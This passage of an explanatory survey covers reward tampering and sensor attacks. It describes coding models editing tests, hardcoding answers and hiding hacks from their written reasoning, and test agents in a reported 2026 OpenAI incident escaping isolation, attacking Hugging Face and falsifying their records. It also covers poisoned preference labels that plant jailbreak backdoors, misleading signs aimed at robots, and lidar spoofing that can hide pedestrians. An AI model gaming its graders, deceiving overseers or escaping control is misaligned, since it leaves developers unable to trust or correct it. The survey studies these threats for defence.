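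The attack looks smaller when measured by the share of steps altered than by other measures. Each change in Hopper was 25 points, about six times the range of the average reward per step, which is 4. Training lasted 600,000 steps, so altering 2% of them could shift rewards by up to 300,000 points in total, an eighth of the 2.4 million that a top-scoring robot would earn over the same number of steps. A check for unusually large or small rewards might catch changes of this size. The attacker could make each change smaller, but would then have to alter more steps.

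Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker the harder goal of making the agent adopt a chosen target policy. Their attack lowers the reward in proportion to how far the agent's action is from the target policy's action. They measured success by the average distance between the two actions during training, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

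In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed pendulum, the attack reduced the distance to a randomly generated target policy from 0.68 to 0.02. The agent has only a few actions to choose from, so the attacker alters the reward only when the agent picks an action that differs from the target's, which happened on about 2% of steps. In Walker2d, a walking robot chooses its movements from a continuous range and almost never matches the target exactly, so the attacker has to alter nearly every reward. With a target policy of medium quality, the distance fell only from 0.50 to 0.33, and the attacker changed the reward by an average of 9.9 points a step, about twice the range of the average reward per step.

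The penalty also has to be large enough. When Xu and Singh made it very small, the agent sometimes behaved much as it would have without an attack, probably because the target policy no longer earned the most reward.

### Opponents that only play the game

All these attackers tamper with data that an outsider would normally have to break in to reach, but an opponent in a game only has to play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs, called adversarial policies, can only place stones or pass, as any player can, so they influence KataGo's behaviour only by changing the state of the game. KataGo receives the true position, and nobody alters its reward or its trained network.

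The adversarial policies play Go badly enough that amateurs can beat them, but they defeat KataGo by leading it into mistakes. The first gets KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while the adversary is ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. To stop this, Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The defended version stayed about as strong, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither looked ahead.

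They then trained a second adversarial policy against the defended version. This policy gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and lose the whole ring at once. The table gives the win rates. "Search" is the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

| KataGo version | Search | Opponent's method | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Early pass | 99.9% |
| Original | 8 positions | Early pass | 15%, or 88% if the opponent simulates KataGo exactly |
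| Defended | None | Captured ring | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 positions | Captured ring | 95.7% |
| Original | 10 million positions | Captured ring | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions a move. More search lowered the adversarial policy's win rate, but the policy still won most games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move. The weakness also remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. The same policy beat other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against.

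Training the first adversarial policy took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues give an upper limit of 14% for their attacks, so training the second policy could have taken up to about a hundred times as much computation as the first. Part of any increase may come from training the second policy to beat KataGo when it looks ahead. But once the method was known, human experts could use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without help from a computer.

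To train an adversarial policy, Wang and colleagues needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, although they didn't use its internal settings. This kind of access is easy to get if anyone can download the program, but harder if its owner keeps it private.

Free access can mislead, as a criticism of another attack on KataGo shows. Lan and colleagues found that adding two well-chosen moves to the board made KataGo play poorly when it searched fewer than 50 positions. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record implies KataGo itself chose a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

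### Feedback the agent can pick up and move

The agent in a simulation can also do the tampering itself. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a three-dimensional world in which the agent has to travel to the objects that store its feedback to corrupt it. Ordinary simulators send the reward directly to the agent, whose actions can't alter it. REALab stores the reward as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can push or carry these blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the reading until the next reward overwrites it, while moving the other corrupts every later reading as well.

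The formal model behind REALab extends the corruption function of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues from rewards to other kinds of feedback. At each step, the agent takes an action and can also send a query, such as "how good would this action be here?" The supervisor answers, and the agent receives

observed feedback = *c*(new state, query, true feedback)

where the physics of the blocks determines the corruption function *c*. Feedback can be a reward, a demonstration or advice, so researchers can compare learning methods that use different kinds. The experimenters keep the true reward to themselves and use it only to judge the agent.

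In the test task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Kumar and colleagues describe how three kinds of learner behaved:

- An agent that learned from rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. Moving the blocks changed the stored number by far more than any apple could.
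- An agent that learned from advice about the value of each action mostly collected apples. But when an apple brought it right next to a block, it picked the block up.
- An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it scored somewhat less than the demonstrator.

The reward learner takes future rewards into account, so it gains from walking to the blocks, whereas the advice learner maximises its feedback one step at a time and tampers only when a single step is enough. Even a short distance therefore protected the feedback from the advice learner, but not from the reward learner.

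Kumar and colleagues can measure tampering exactly by comparing the number written to the blocks with the number the agent reads. This comparison doesn't show whether the agent learned to move a block or just bumped into it, so they recommend also comparing the agent's true score with another agent's.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a remedy. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to score the other. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 point for picking up an apple and 0 for moving a block, and that moving the block adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. An ordinary learner gets 10 for moving the block and 1 for picking up the apple, so it learns to move the block. With the remedy, when the agent moves the block, the extra 10 points go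 to whichever action it asked about. Picking up the apple then gets 11 and moving the block gets 10, so the apple stays 1 point ahead, as it would without tampering.

In the experiments, agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did the task well, while standard methods led to tampering. But the proof requires tampering to add the same amount whatever the agent asks about, and Uesato and colleagues accept that many realistic kinds don't. If tampering replaced all feedback with a fixed number, for example, no method could learn from it. The supervisor must also judge the long-term effects of each action accurately. The experiments used computer-generated approval that met this condition, but a human supervisor might not meet it.

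In REALab, the agent has to work to gain access to the feedback mechanism, and the experimenters decide how much work by choosing where to put the blocks. Kumar and colleagues expect more tampering when the feedback mechanism is close to things the agent needs for its task, or when one high-level command can set off a long series of movements. Robotics laboratories often keep a robot's workspace physically separate from the computers that calculate its reward. This is harder when the task requires the agent to talk to the person who supplies its feedback.

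## Language models: graders, tests and preference labels

In REALab, the experimenters decided how far the agent had to travel to reach its feedback. A language model that writes software can often reach its feedback with almost no extra effort. It works through a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands on a computer. To train it, developers typically give it a software project with a known fault, let it work, then run tests and reward it if the repaired code passes. The tests, the settings of the program that runs them and the logs of what the model did are also files. If developers leave them on the computer where the model works, it can reach them with the same commands it uses for the task.

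Most of the experiments below tested models after training, when a passing score no longer changes them. These experiments show habits the models already had, probably learned at least partly from earlier training on similar tests.

### Graders that run the agent's own code

A grader usually has to run the code it is grading, which gives that code a chance to affect the grade. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary grader with a stricter one. The ordinary grader used a standard testing program that runs the submitted code and loads other files the model supplied, so a submission could interfere with how the program reported its results. The strict grader ran the solution separately and compared its answers with the expected ones as text.

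Hu and colleagues trained four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard programming problems and rewarded them for passing the ordinary grader. In some runs, the prompt described three known ways to fool that grader. All four models learned to fool it, and their pass rate rose under the ordinary grader but stayed near zero under a stricter one. Prompts that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced this but didn't prevent it. All four models also learned to fool the grader in runs where the prompt didn't mention the tricks and the models had only read documents about the testing environment earlier in training.

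In these later runs, the models' written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma. A developer who relied on reading the reasoning would have missed these hacks.

The strict grader blocked all three tricks but still passed some solutions that hardcoded the expected answers to particular tests. So isolating the grader can protect it from tampering, but a model that knows the test cases can still exploit them.

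Once one model has learned a trick, others can copy it with much less effort. Hu and colleagues showed other models ten submissions by one of the trained models that had passed the ordinary grader on other problems, then asked them to write their own solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 used a trick to pass in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. ENISA distinguishes devising an attack from repeating it. Here, devising the trick took 500 steps of training, while repeating it took a prompt with examples.

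In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on tasks that started with flattery and ended with altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model a copy of its own training code, including the function that calculated its reward. Although the model could easily edit this function, it did so in only 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials.

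### Editing tests and exploiting them

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) counted rewriting a test, which is tampering, separately from hardcoding its answers, which exploits the test without changing it. Eight models from five companies attempted nine programming problems five times each, for 360 runs in total. The tests were faulty and either rejected some valid answers or contained wrong data. The models could open the test files, and Gomez didn't count reading them as hacking.

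The models hacked the tests in 85 of the 360 runs, or 23.6%. They hardcoded answers in 50 of these runs and edited the test files in the other 35. Gomez then repeated the experiment with a tool for reporting faulty tests to a human reviewer, with a written policy that prohibited both kinds of hacking, and with the tool and the policy together.

| Condition (360 runs each) | Hardcoded answers | Edited test files | Edits accompanied by a correct solution |
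|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Written policy | 12 | 23 | 18 |
| Tool and policy | 4 | 15 | 6 |

Across all four conditions, the models hardcoded answers 98 times and edited tests 95 times. Google's two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits. Edits accounted for three quarters of their hacking, compared with an eighth for the other six models.

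Most of the edits didn't help a wrong answer pass. In the first condition, 30 of the 35 edits came with a correct solution, so the model may have been repairing a test that would have rejected it. Across all four conditions, only 10 edits got a wrong answer accepted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made all of them. But the models mentioned their edits in only 3 of the 95 submitted answers, so a developer would usually not have known that the test had changed. The rate of tampering in the first condition was 9.7% of runs if every test edit counts, and 0.6% if only edits that got a wrong answer accepted count.

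The choice of models also raised the overall rate. Gomez screened 14 models and kept those that hacked in at least 8% of runs, with one exception that was already in the study. Including the six that fell short, two of which never hacked, lowers the rate without tool or policy from 23.6% to 15.1%. Among the eight models in the main experiment, the rate also varied by problem, from 2.5% to 77.5%.

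Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 30 problems with tests that no correct program could pass. They forbade it to change the tests and ran each problem twice. The model hacked in 27% of the 60 runs (90% confidence interval 18% to 37%). Adding a page of written principles to the prompt cut this to 2%, but adding one more sentence, worded as an instruction from the task's owner to disregard such rules, undid most of the improvement. Meek and colleagues labelled the model's hacking edits by type, including changes to the tests, but did not publish a count for each type, so Gomez's figures are still more useful for comparing edits with exploits.

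### Why frequency is a poor measure of cost

The rarer kind of hack is not necessarily harder, because hacking can become less frequent while the effort it takes stays the same. Gomez's written policy reduced hardcoding by 76% and edits by 34% without making any file harder to reach. Meek and colleagues reduced hacking to zero in some tests by adjusting the model's internal activity as it reasoned, also without moving the test files.

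The available tools can matter too. The three OpenAI models Gomez tested didn't have the text editor the other models had, and they made only one of the 95 edits. They could still change files with other commands, so the missing editor may explain only part of the difference. A direct comparison of the effort each kind of hack takes would need to measure its steps or computing time.

In these experiments, how much reward an agent gives up by hacking seems to matter more than access. Gomez also tested the models on nine problems with working tests, and the hacking rate approached zero. This fits Ring and Orseau's calculation, in which an agent that can earn a high reward honestly has less reason to tamper. When the tests reject correct work, honest effort earns little, so the agent gives up almost no reward by hacking.

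### Environments that contain no answer

That result also supports an objection to treating these experiments as evidence about the models. If hacking nearly disappears when the tests work, the problem may lie in particular test environments, which developers could repair. Several known cases did involve carelessly built environments. Developers often build a coding task by rewinding a real project to a date before somebody fixed a bug, and the later fix may remain in the project's history. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites a report by the software company Cursor that one leading model had found the existing fix in most of its successful repairs. The model's score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the history and the web.

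Gui tested whether models would keep looking for an answer when there was none to find. Nine models attempted each of 20 repair tasks three times. The tasks came from the large software projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Gui blocked the internet and removed later changes from each project's history. The models could read files but not change them, so they couldn't edit the tests, and the study measures only attempts to obtain an answer. Gui counted it as honest work if a model remembered a fix from training or came across one while browsing the history in the usual way.

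Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer anyway. Some looked for later versions of the project, others tried to recover deleted data, and others searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. At least one model made such an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the project already had a fix and tried to download it. When this and several other attempts failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code. A DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a benchmark, and kept searching.

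The attempts were concentrated on the harder tasks. Gui judged difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated runs, since a task that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail is at the edge of their ability. The two tasks with no attempts, correcting an email address and adding a label for a file type, were among those with the least variation. The baseline model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no clear attempt on any task. Gui lists the kinds of attempt for each model and task instead of the share of runs that included an attempt, so the results can't be compared directly with Gomez's 23.6%.

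The objection is therefore right about successful hacks but not about attempts. Gui's restrictions kept the models from getting the answers, so a well-built environment can make this kind of hacking much harder. But the models looked for answers even when there were none to find. Gui believes they learned this habit in earlier training environments that leaked answers. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't examine how the models were trained, and some of the searches, such as checking which software is installed, can also be ordinary engineering. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke hacking, so attempts are probably rarer in everyday work.

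### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment. The tests were cybersecurity tasks in which an agent proves it has broken into a practice program by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

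According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their shared message board. As in the experiments by Gomez and Gui, the trouble was concentrated in the tasks that the models were least likely to solve honestly.

The evaluation organisation METR and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive appeared to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026)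 adds, in a summary with the same title, that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task.

Greenblatt recounts that the agents found a general method for producing correct flags within four hours. But they had read a paper about the evaluation and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent the following days trying to make their flags look legitimate. Among other things, they tried to change the programs they were supposed to break into, manipulate the scorer and falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained falsified output, though only in small tests. METR didn't see the agents succeed in altering the original records after the fact.

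OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. OpenAI says none of this work improved their scores. Producing a false answer had taken hours, but hundreds of agents then spent several days trying and failing to get it past a check they had imagined. Keeping a grader's workings secret can evidently make it much harder to deceive, but here the secrecy also gave the agents their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

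Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume, in their argument about advanced agents, that an agent would lose little by experimenting to find out what determines its reward. An agent with an impossible task did lose little, because it had little chance of earning the score it gave up. The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. METR inferred them largely from the agents' written reasoning, and there was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.

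On 19 July, after the period METR studied, some agents went further and tampered with OpenAI's cloud environment, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). OpenAI says agents also gained administrator access to a group of research computers that supported its virtual machines.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI also says that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that those using the most reasoning effort drove the incident. OpenAI had tested the agents with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. Gomez notes that OpenAI later concluded that its monitoring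 of the agents' reasoning would have flagged the activity more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these evaluations.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had doubted that isolating the reward process would keep working as agents became more capable. Isolation was enough in Gui's experiment but not at OpenAI, although the OpenAI agents were more numerous, shared what they learned and had been given tasks that called for breaking into software. The same barrier can thus be harder for one group of agents to get past than for another.

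### Outsiders who alter preference labels

An outside attacker doesn't start with the agent's access to the grader, but outsiders help produce the data behind some rewards. To make a chatbot helpful and harmless, developers often show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the chatbot's reward. A paid annotator can poison this reward by giving false labels, without breaking into any computer. Studies usually measure the effort required as the share of labels the attacker has to falsify.

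Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a secret word that would make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Falsely labelling 0.5% of the training data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. The chatbot trained with that reward model was harder to corrupt, and reliably learned the behaviour only when about 5% of the data was falsely labelled.

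Some developers leave out the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices, a method called direct preference optimization. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that falsifying 0.5% of the data was enough to attack this method if the attacker chose the examples with the most influence on training. They put the requirement for methods with a separate reward model at 4% or more. Part of the difference comes from how the examples were selected, which requires more knowledge than an ordinary annotator would have.

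In a set of 40,000 comparisons, 0.5% is 200 labels and 5% is 2,000. One determined annotator might supply 200, but 2,000 would probably take several people working together. These percentages may not hold for bigger datasets. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same as the dataset grew. If preference labels behave the same way, the required share would shrink as developers collect more labels, and a percentage measured on a small dataset would overstate how many labels an attacker needs for a large one. The chatbots in both studies of preference labels had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

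## Hardware experiments on sensors and physical objects

The attackers described so far all worked through software. Attacks on sensors and physical objects need equipment or materials, and some researchers have published how much theirs cost.

Most of these experiments target the sensors of self-driving cars. They usually test one sensor, or the software that detects objects in its data. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn that a successful attack on one of these components doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will do anything dangerous.

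### The 2015 lidar experiment

Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. A car's lidar does this in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots. The receiver can't easily distinguish an echo of its own pulse from similar light sent by somebody else, which can produce a dot where there is nothing.

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). They set up the ibeo LUX 3, a vehicle lidar, in a laboratory facing a wall one metre away. When their device sent false echoes, the lidar showed additional objects 20 to 70 metres away. Its tracking software classified the false walls as large unknown objects, and sometimes as cars. But it couldn't follow a false wall over time, and registered one as three new objects in less than half a second.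 The attack required no knowledge of the lidar's internal workings.

The experiment became known for its low cost, but reported figures differ. Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, put the two transceivers at US$49.90. That figure does not appear in the original paper by Petit and colleagues, which lists a light detector at $0.65 and a laser at $43.25 ($43.90 together) and describes the hardware as costing less than $60. Petit and colleagues also used two pulse generators and an oscilloscope, but did not give their prices.

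Later accounts also overstated what the device had done. Pham and Xiong write that it made a vehicle start an emergency stop, but Petit and colleagues tested the lidar by itself and left the attack's effect on driving decisions to future work. The news site TechSpot reported that the device could fool cars from up to 330 feet (about 100 metres). The laser had roughly that range, but Petit and colleagues did not test the attack's range. They expected an attack from farther away to cost more, because at 100 metres the lidar's pulses would land almost 1.5 metres apart and a single small detector would probably miss them.

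### Making real objects disappear

A false object may make a car brake unnecessarily, while hiding a real one could lead the car to hit somebody. Early attempts to hide objects were weak. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes one from 2017 in which a strong laser hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) used a less forceful method in *You Can't See Me*. Lidars and driving software automatically discard some readings, such as those that seem to come from right next to the sensor. The researchers exploited this filtering to remove the points from real obstacles before the software looked for objects.

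The tests used the VLP-16, an older spinning lidar that most earlier studies had also used. The attack affected up to 45 degrees of the lidar's view and worked outdoors up to 10 metres from the device. Against a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, it had a success rate of 92.7%, where success meant removing 90% of an obstacle's points. The attacker had to know how the lidar model behaved, which they could learn from public manuals or by buying one, and possibly which of two common families of driving software the car used. They did not need access to the car's object detector.

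Removing 90% of the points may not be enough to hide an obstacle. In later tests with a different lidar and detector, a pedestrian seemed to vanish completely only when at least 95% of the points were removed. So the 92.7% may not be the rate at which a car would have missed the obstacle.

### Randomised timing and marked pulses

Older lidars fire on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who knows the schedule can place false points precisely. Petit and colleagues suggested in 2015 that lidars could vary their timing unpredictably. Many newer models do, and some also mark their pulses (pulse fingerprinting) so that they can recognise their own echoes and ignore other light. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, not to keep out attackers. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists nine lidar models. Five of the six newer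 ones randomise their timing, and none of the three older ones does.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues presented the first large-scale test of these features at a security conference in 2024. They attacked nine lidars and examined the effect on three types of object detector. With better optics and electronics, they could add more than 6,000 false points to the VLP-16's picture, compared with about 200 in earlier studies. They could also arrange the points in the shape of a car, a person or a line of text. The VLP-16 was the only one that allowed this much control. Earlier studies had often assumed that an attacker could draw any shape, so their results may not apply to other lidars.

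Randomised timing was much less effective at preventing attackers from hiding objects. To hide something, an attacker can overwhelm the receiver with light, which doesn't require putting each false point in a particular place or knowing the lidar's schedule. In the study, this attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

Marked pulses gave better protection at first, limiting the removal attack to a 2.1% success rate in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. The follow-up also introduced a stronger version of the attack that uses partial knowledge of how the lidar scans. Indoors, from two metres away, the stronger attack removed all the points in the targeted area from one lidar with marked pulses, the Hesai AT128, and 96% from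 another, the Hesai XT32. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres from the XT32 with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. A third model's marks were so weak that the older attack worked against it.

The protection therefore depends on the quality of the marks, but more complex marks require more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes. Using power to recognise pulses also shortens the distance at which the lidar can detect objects.

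Randomised timing in the newer lidars may protect against attacks that add false points but not against those that overwhelm the receiver. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes it as an effective defence against false points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), which concerns overwhelming the receiver, calls both randomised timing and marked pulses insufficient to prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian.

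*D-SLAMSpoof* also concerns a different target, robots that work out where they are by comparing lidar scans with a map. False points in the scans can make these robots misjudge their position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* extends the attack to surroundings of any shape, but it assumes that the attacker knows the lidar's scanning pattern.

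Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think defenders should easily notice that somebody is overwhelming a lidar, because the attack scatters points at random. *Neural Reconstruction* adds that, in the point cloud alone, the false points look statistically the same as real ones. A car could thus detect the attack without being able to tell which points to trust. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the complete light signal that reaches the lidar, which contains more information than the point cloud.

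Another proposal is to strengthen the marks that a lidar uses to recognise its own light. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip designed to measure distance only from echoes of its own laser. Its designers assume that an attacker may know how the defence works and can send light at any time and at any strength, but can't predict the random choices the lidar makes for each shot.

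*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used electromagnetic interference instead of light to disturb a lidar. The interference acts on the lidar's electronics, so a defence that only checks the light arriving at the receiver might not stop it.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also moved the experiment from the laboratory to a road. They compared their work with eight earlier physical tests of lidar attacks, none of which had worked from more than 15 metres away or against a vehicle approaching at more than 5 km/h. Their system could aim at a lidar 110 metres away on a car driving at 60 km/h.

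They placed the device beside a straight, flat private road, with a pedestrian standing 10 metres from the device and 2 metres from the driving lane. A person drove the car towards them four times at each of six speeds. The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two lidars, one without marked pulses and one with them, and shows how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Livox Horizon (no marked pulses): attack success | Horizon: detection without attack | Hesai AT128 (marked pulses): attack success | AT128: detection without attack |
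|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to stop once the brakes are on. The attack on the Horizon hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was too close to stop in time, and speed made no clear difference. The AT128 result is harder to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time between 20 and 30 metres, even without an attack. The laser may therefore have had little effect at that range. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop in success mainly to their own receiver, which sometimes missed the lidar's light.

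The same device could also add more than 1,000 false points in front of a car moving at 60 km/h, but only against an older lidar that fires on a fixed schedule. Newer lidars therefore protect better against false obstacles than against the removal of real ones. A false obstacle might make a car brake even if it appears only for a moment, whereas removal has to work for many measurements in a row.

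The attack still had limits. The researchers knew the lidar's height and set their device to match, and the system could turn only from side to side, so a hilly or winding road would have been harder. They also note that companies such as Waymo may have countermeasures.

### Cameras, radar and other sensors

A camera can record only a limited range of brightness, so a strong light can wash out everything else in the picture. Petit and colleagues shone lamps, from 0.5 to 2 metres away, and a laser pointer at the MobilEye C2-270, a camera that warns drivers of hazards. In a dark room, a small panel of lights half a metre away blinded the camera for more than five seconds, and the camera never adjusted to the laser. When the researchers showed it a video of a road and switched on the laser, it no longer detected the vehicle ahead.

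Blinding the camera with a laser required little knowledge and cheap equipment, but careful aim. The beam was only 1.5 millimetres wide at half a metre, and the camera's lens was about 5 millimetres wide, so hitting the lens by hand on a moving car would be very difficult. Petit and colleagues suggested adding a second camera with an overlapping view, since a narrow beam can blind only one camera at a time.

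Radar works like lidar but uses radio waves, and it can also register an outside signal as an echo. Pham and Xiong describe two attempts to exploit this. In 2014, Chauhan made an object 121 metres away appear to be 15 metres away, using a research radio device rather than a car's own radar. In 2016, Yan and colleagues tried to feed false signals to the radar of a Tesla Model S, but failed because the radar is inactive so much of the time that they couldn't send the signal at the right moment.

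Drowning out a radar's signal is easier than forging one. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* that this has stopped radars from detecting nearby vehicles. They also report that a similar attack on the ultrasonic sensors that cars use for parking worked from up to 10 metres away on a car in reverse gear. Both kinds of attack, they add, apply only to slow vehicles.

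A GPS receiver calculates its location from faint satellite radio signals, and civilian signals carry no direct proof of their origin. An attacker with a stronger transmitter can therefore replace them and make the receiver report a false position. Petit and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which Bhatti and Humphreys used counterfeit signals to take covert control of ships. Modas and colleagues describe simulations in which replaying recorded signals shifted a receiver's calculated position by hundreds of kilometres. They classify these attacks as requiring full knowledge of the receiver, which is more than Petit and colleagues needed to attack their lidar.

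Phones, drones and cars also contain motion sensors, many of which measure the movement of a tiny weight on a spring. Sound at the right pitch can shake the weight, making the sensor report movement that isn't happening. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 models of these sensors from five manufacturers. Sound falsified the output of 75% of the models, and the researchers could control the output of 65%. With a five-dollar speaker, they made a fitness tracker count steps that nobody had taken. Some programmes reward people for their step counts, so this is a direct way to falsify a physically measured score.

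### Altered objects and printed text

All these attacks send a false signal to a sensor. An attacker can instead put a sticker on a traffic sign, so that the camera takes an accurate picture but the software misinterprets it. Image-recognition software often relies on details that people ignore, so a small change to a sign's appearance can alter the result.

Modas and colleagues describe a similar experiment with lidar, in which researchers designed the shape of an object so that a lidar-based detector would overlook it. When the researchers had full knowledge of the detector, the object went undetected 71% of the time. Without this knowledge, they could search for a shape by trial and error, but the resulting objects rarely worked in a real setting. Cao and colleagues add that such objects are impractical because they must be made with extreme accuracy.

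Commercial products may also react differently from the software that researchers use. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, a 2025 study of altered signs and commercial traffic-sign recognition systems found that some attacks from earlier research succeeded every time against one function of one product but didn't carry over to other products. One reason was that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. An attacker who wants to hide a sign may have to fool the system during the whole approach, since a single correct detection could be enough for it to store the sign.

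Projected images fall between signals and objects. In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone carrying a small projector displayed false traffic signs to a car with a Mobileye driver-assistance system, and the system classified them as real. Projection leaves nothing behind when the light goes off, but it requires electronics and an operator.

A newer kind of attack uses written text. Some robots now choose their actions with a vision-language model, a language model that can also interpret images. Such a model can read text in a scene and may follow it as an instruction, even if it is on a sign put up by a stranger. The attack can succeed even when the camera works correctly and the model reads the sign accurately.

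*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with misleading instructions on simulated drones and self-driving cars, and on a small robotic car in a real building. The signs misled the robots in most trials. They worked best on drones that were following an object and less well on drones choosing a place to land. The researchers used software to optimise the signs' wording and appearance, so an improvised sign would probably work less often. The results come from particular models and scenes. A developer could also train a model to ignore such text or keep it from acting on anything it reads.

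Using printed text on an altered object reduces the work an attacker must do more than it changes the object's effect. A sticker that exploits a quirk of one image classifier may be useless against another, and designing it usually requires detailed knowledge of the software. Written instructions rely on the ability to read, which all models targeted this way are meant to have, so an attacker may be able to use the same sign against different robots without knowing how any of them work.

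### What the equipment costs

The table lists the published prices of equipment. Blank cells mark experiments without a known price.

| Experiment | Target | Greatest distance tested | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | Lidar | 1 m | $43.90 for a detector and a laser |
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | Camera | 2 m | Less than $60 for all the commodity hardware in the study |
| Trippel and colleagues, 2017 | Motion sensors | | $5 for a speaker |
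| *MobilBye*, 2019 | Driver-assistance camera | | |
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | Older lidar | 10 m | |
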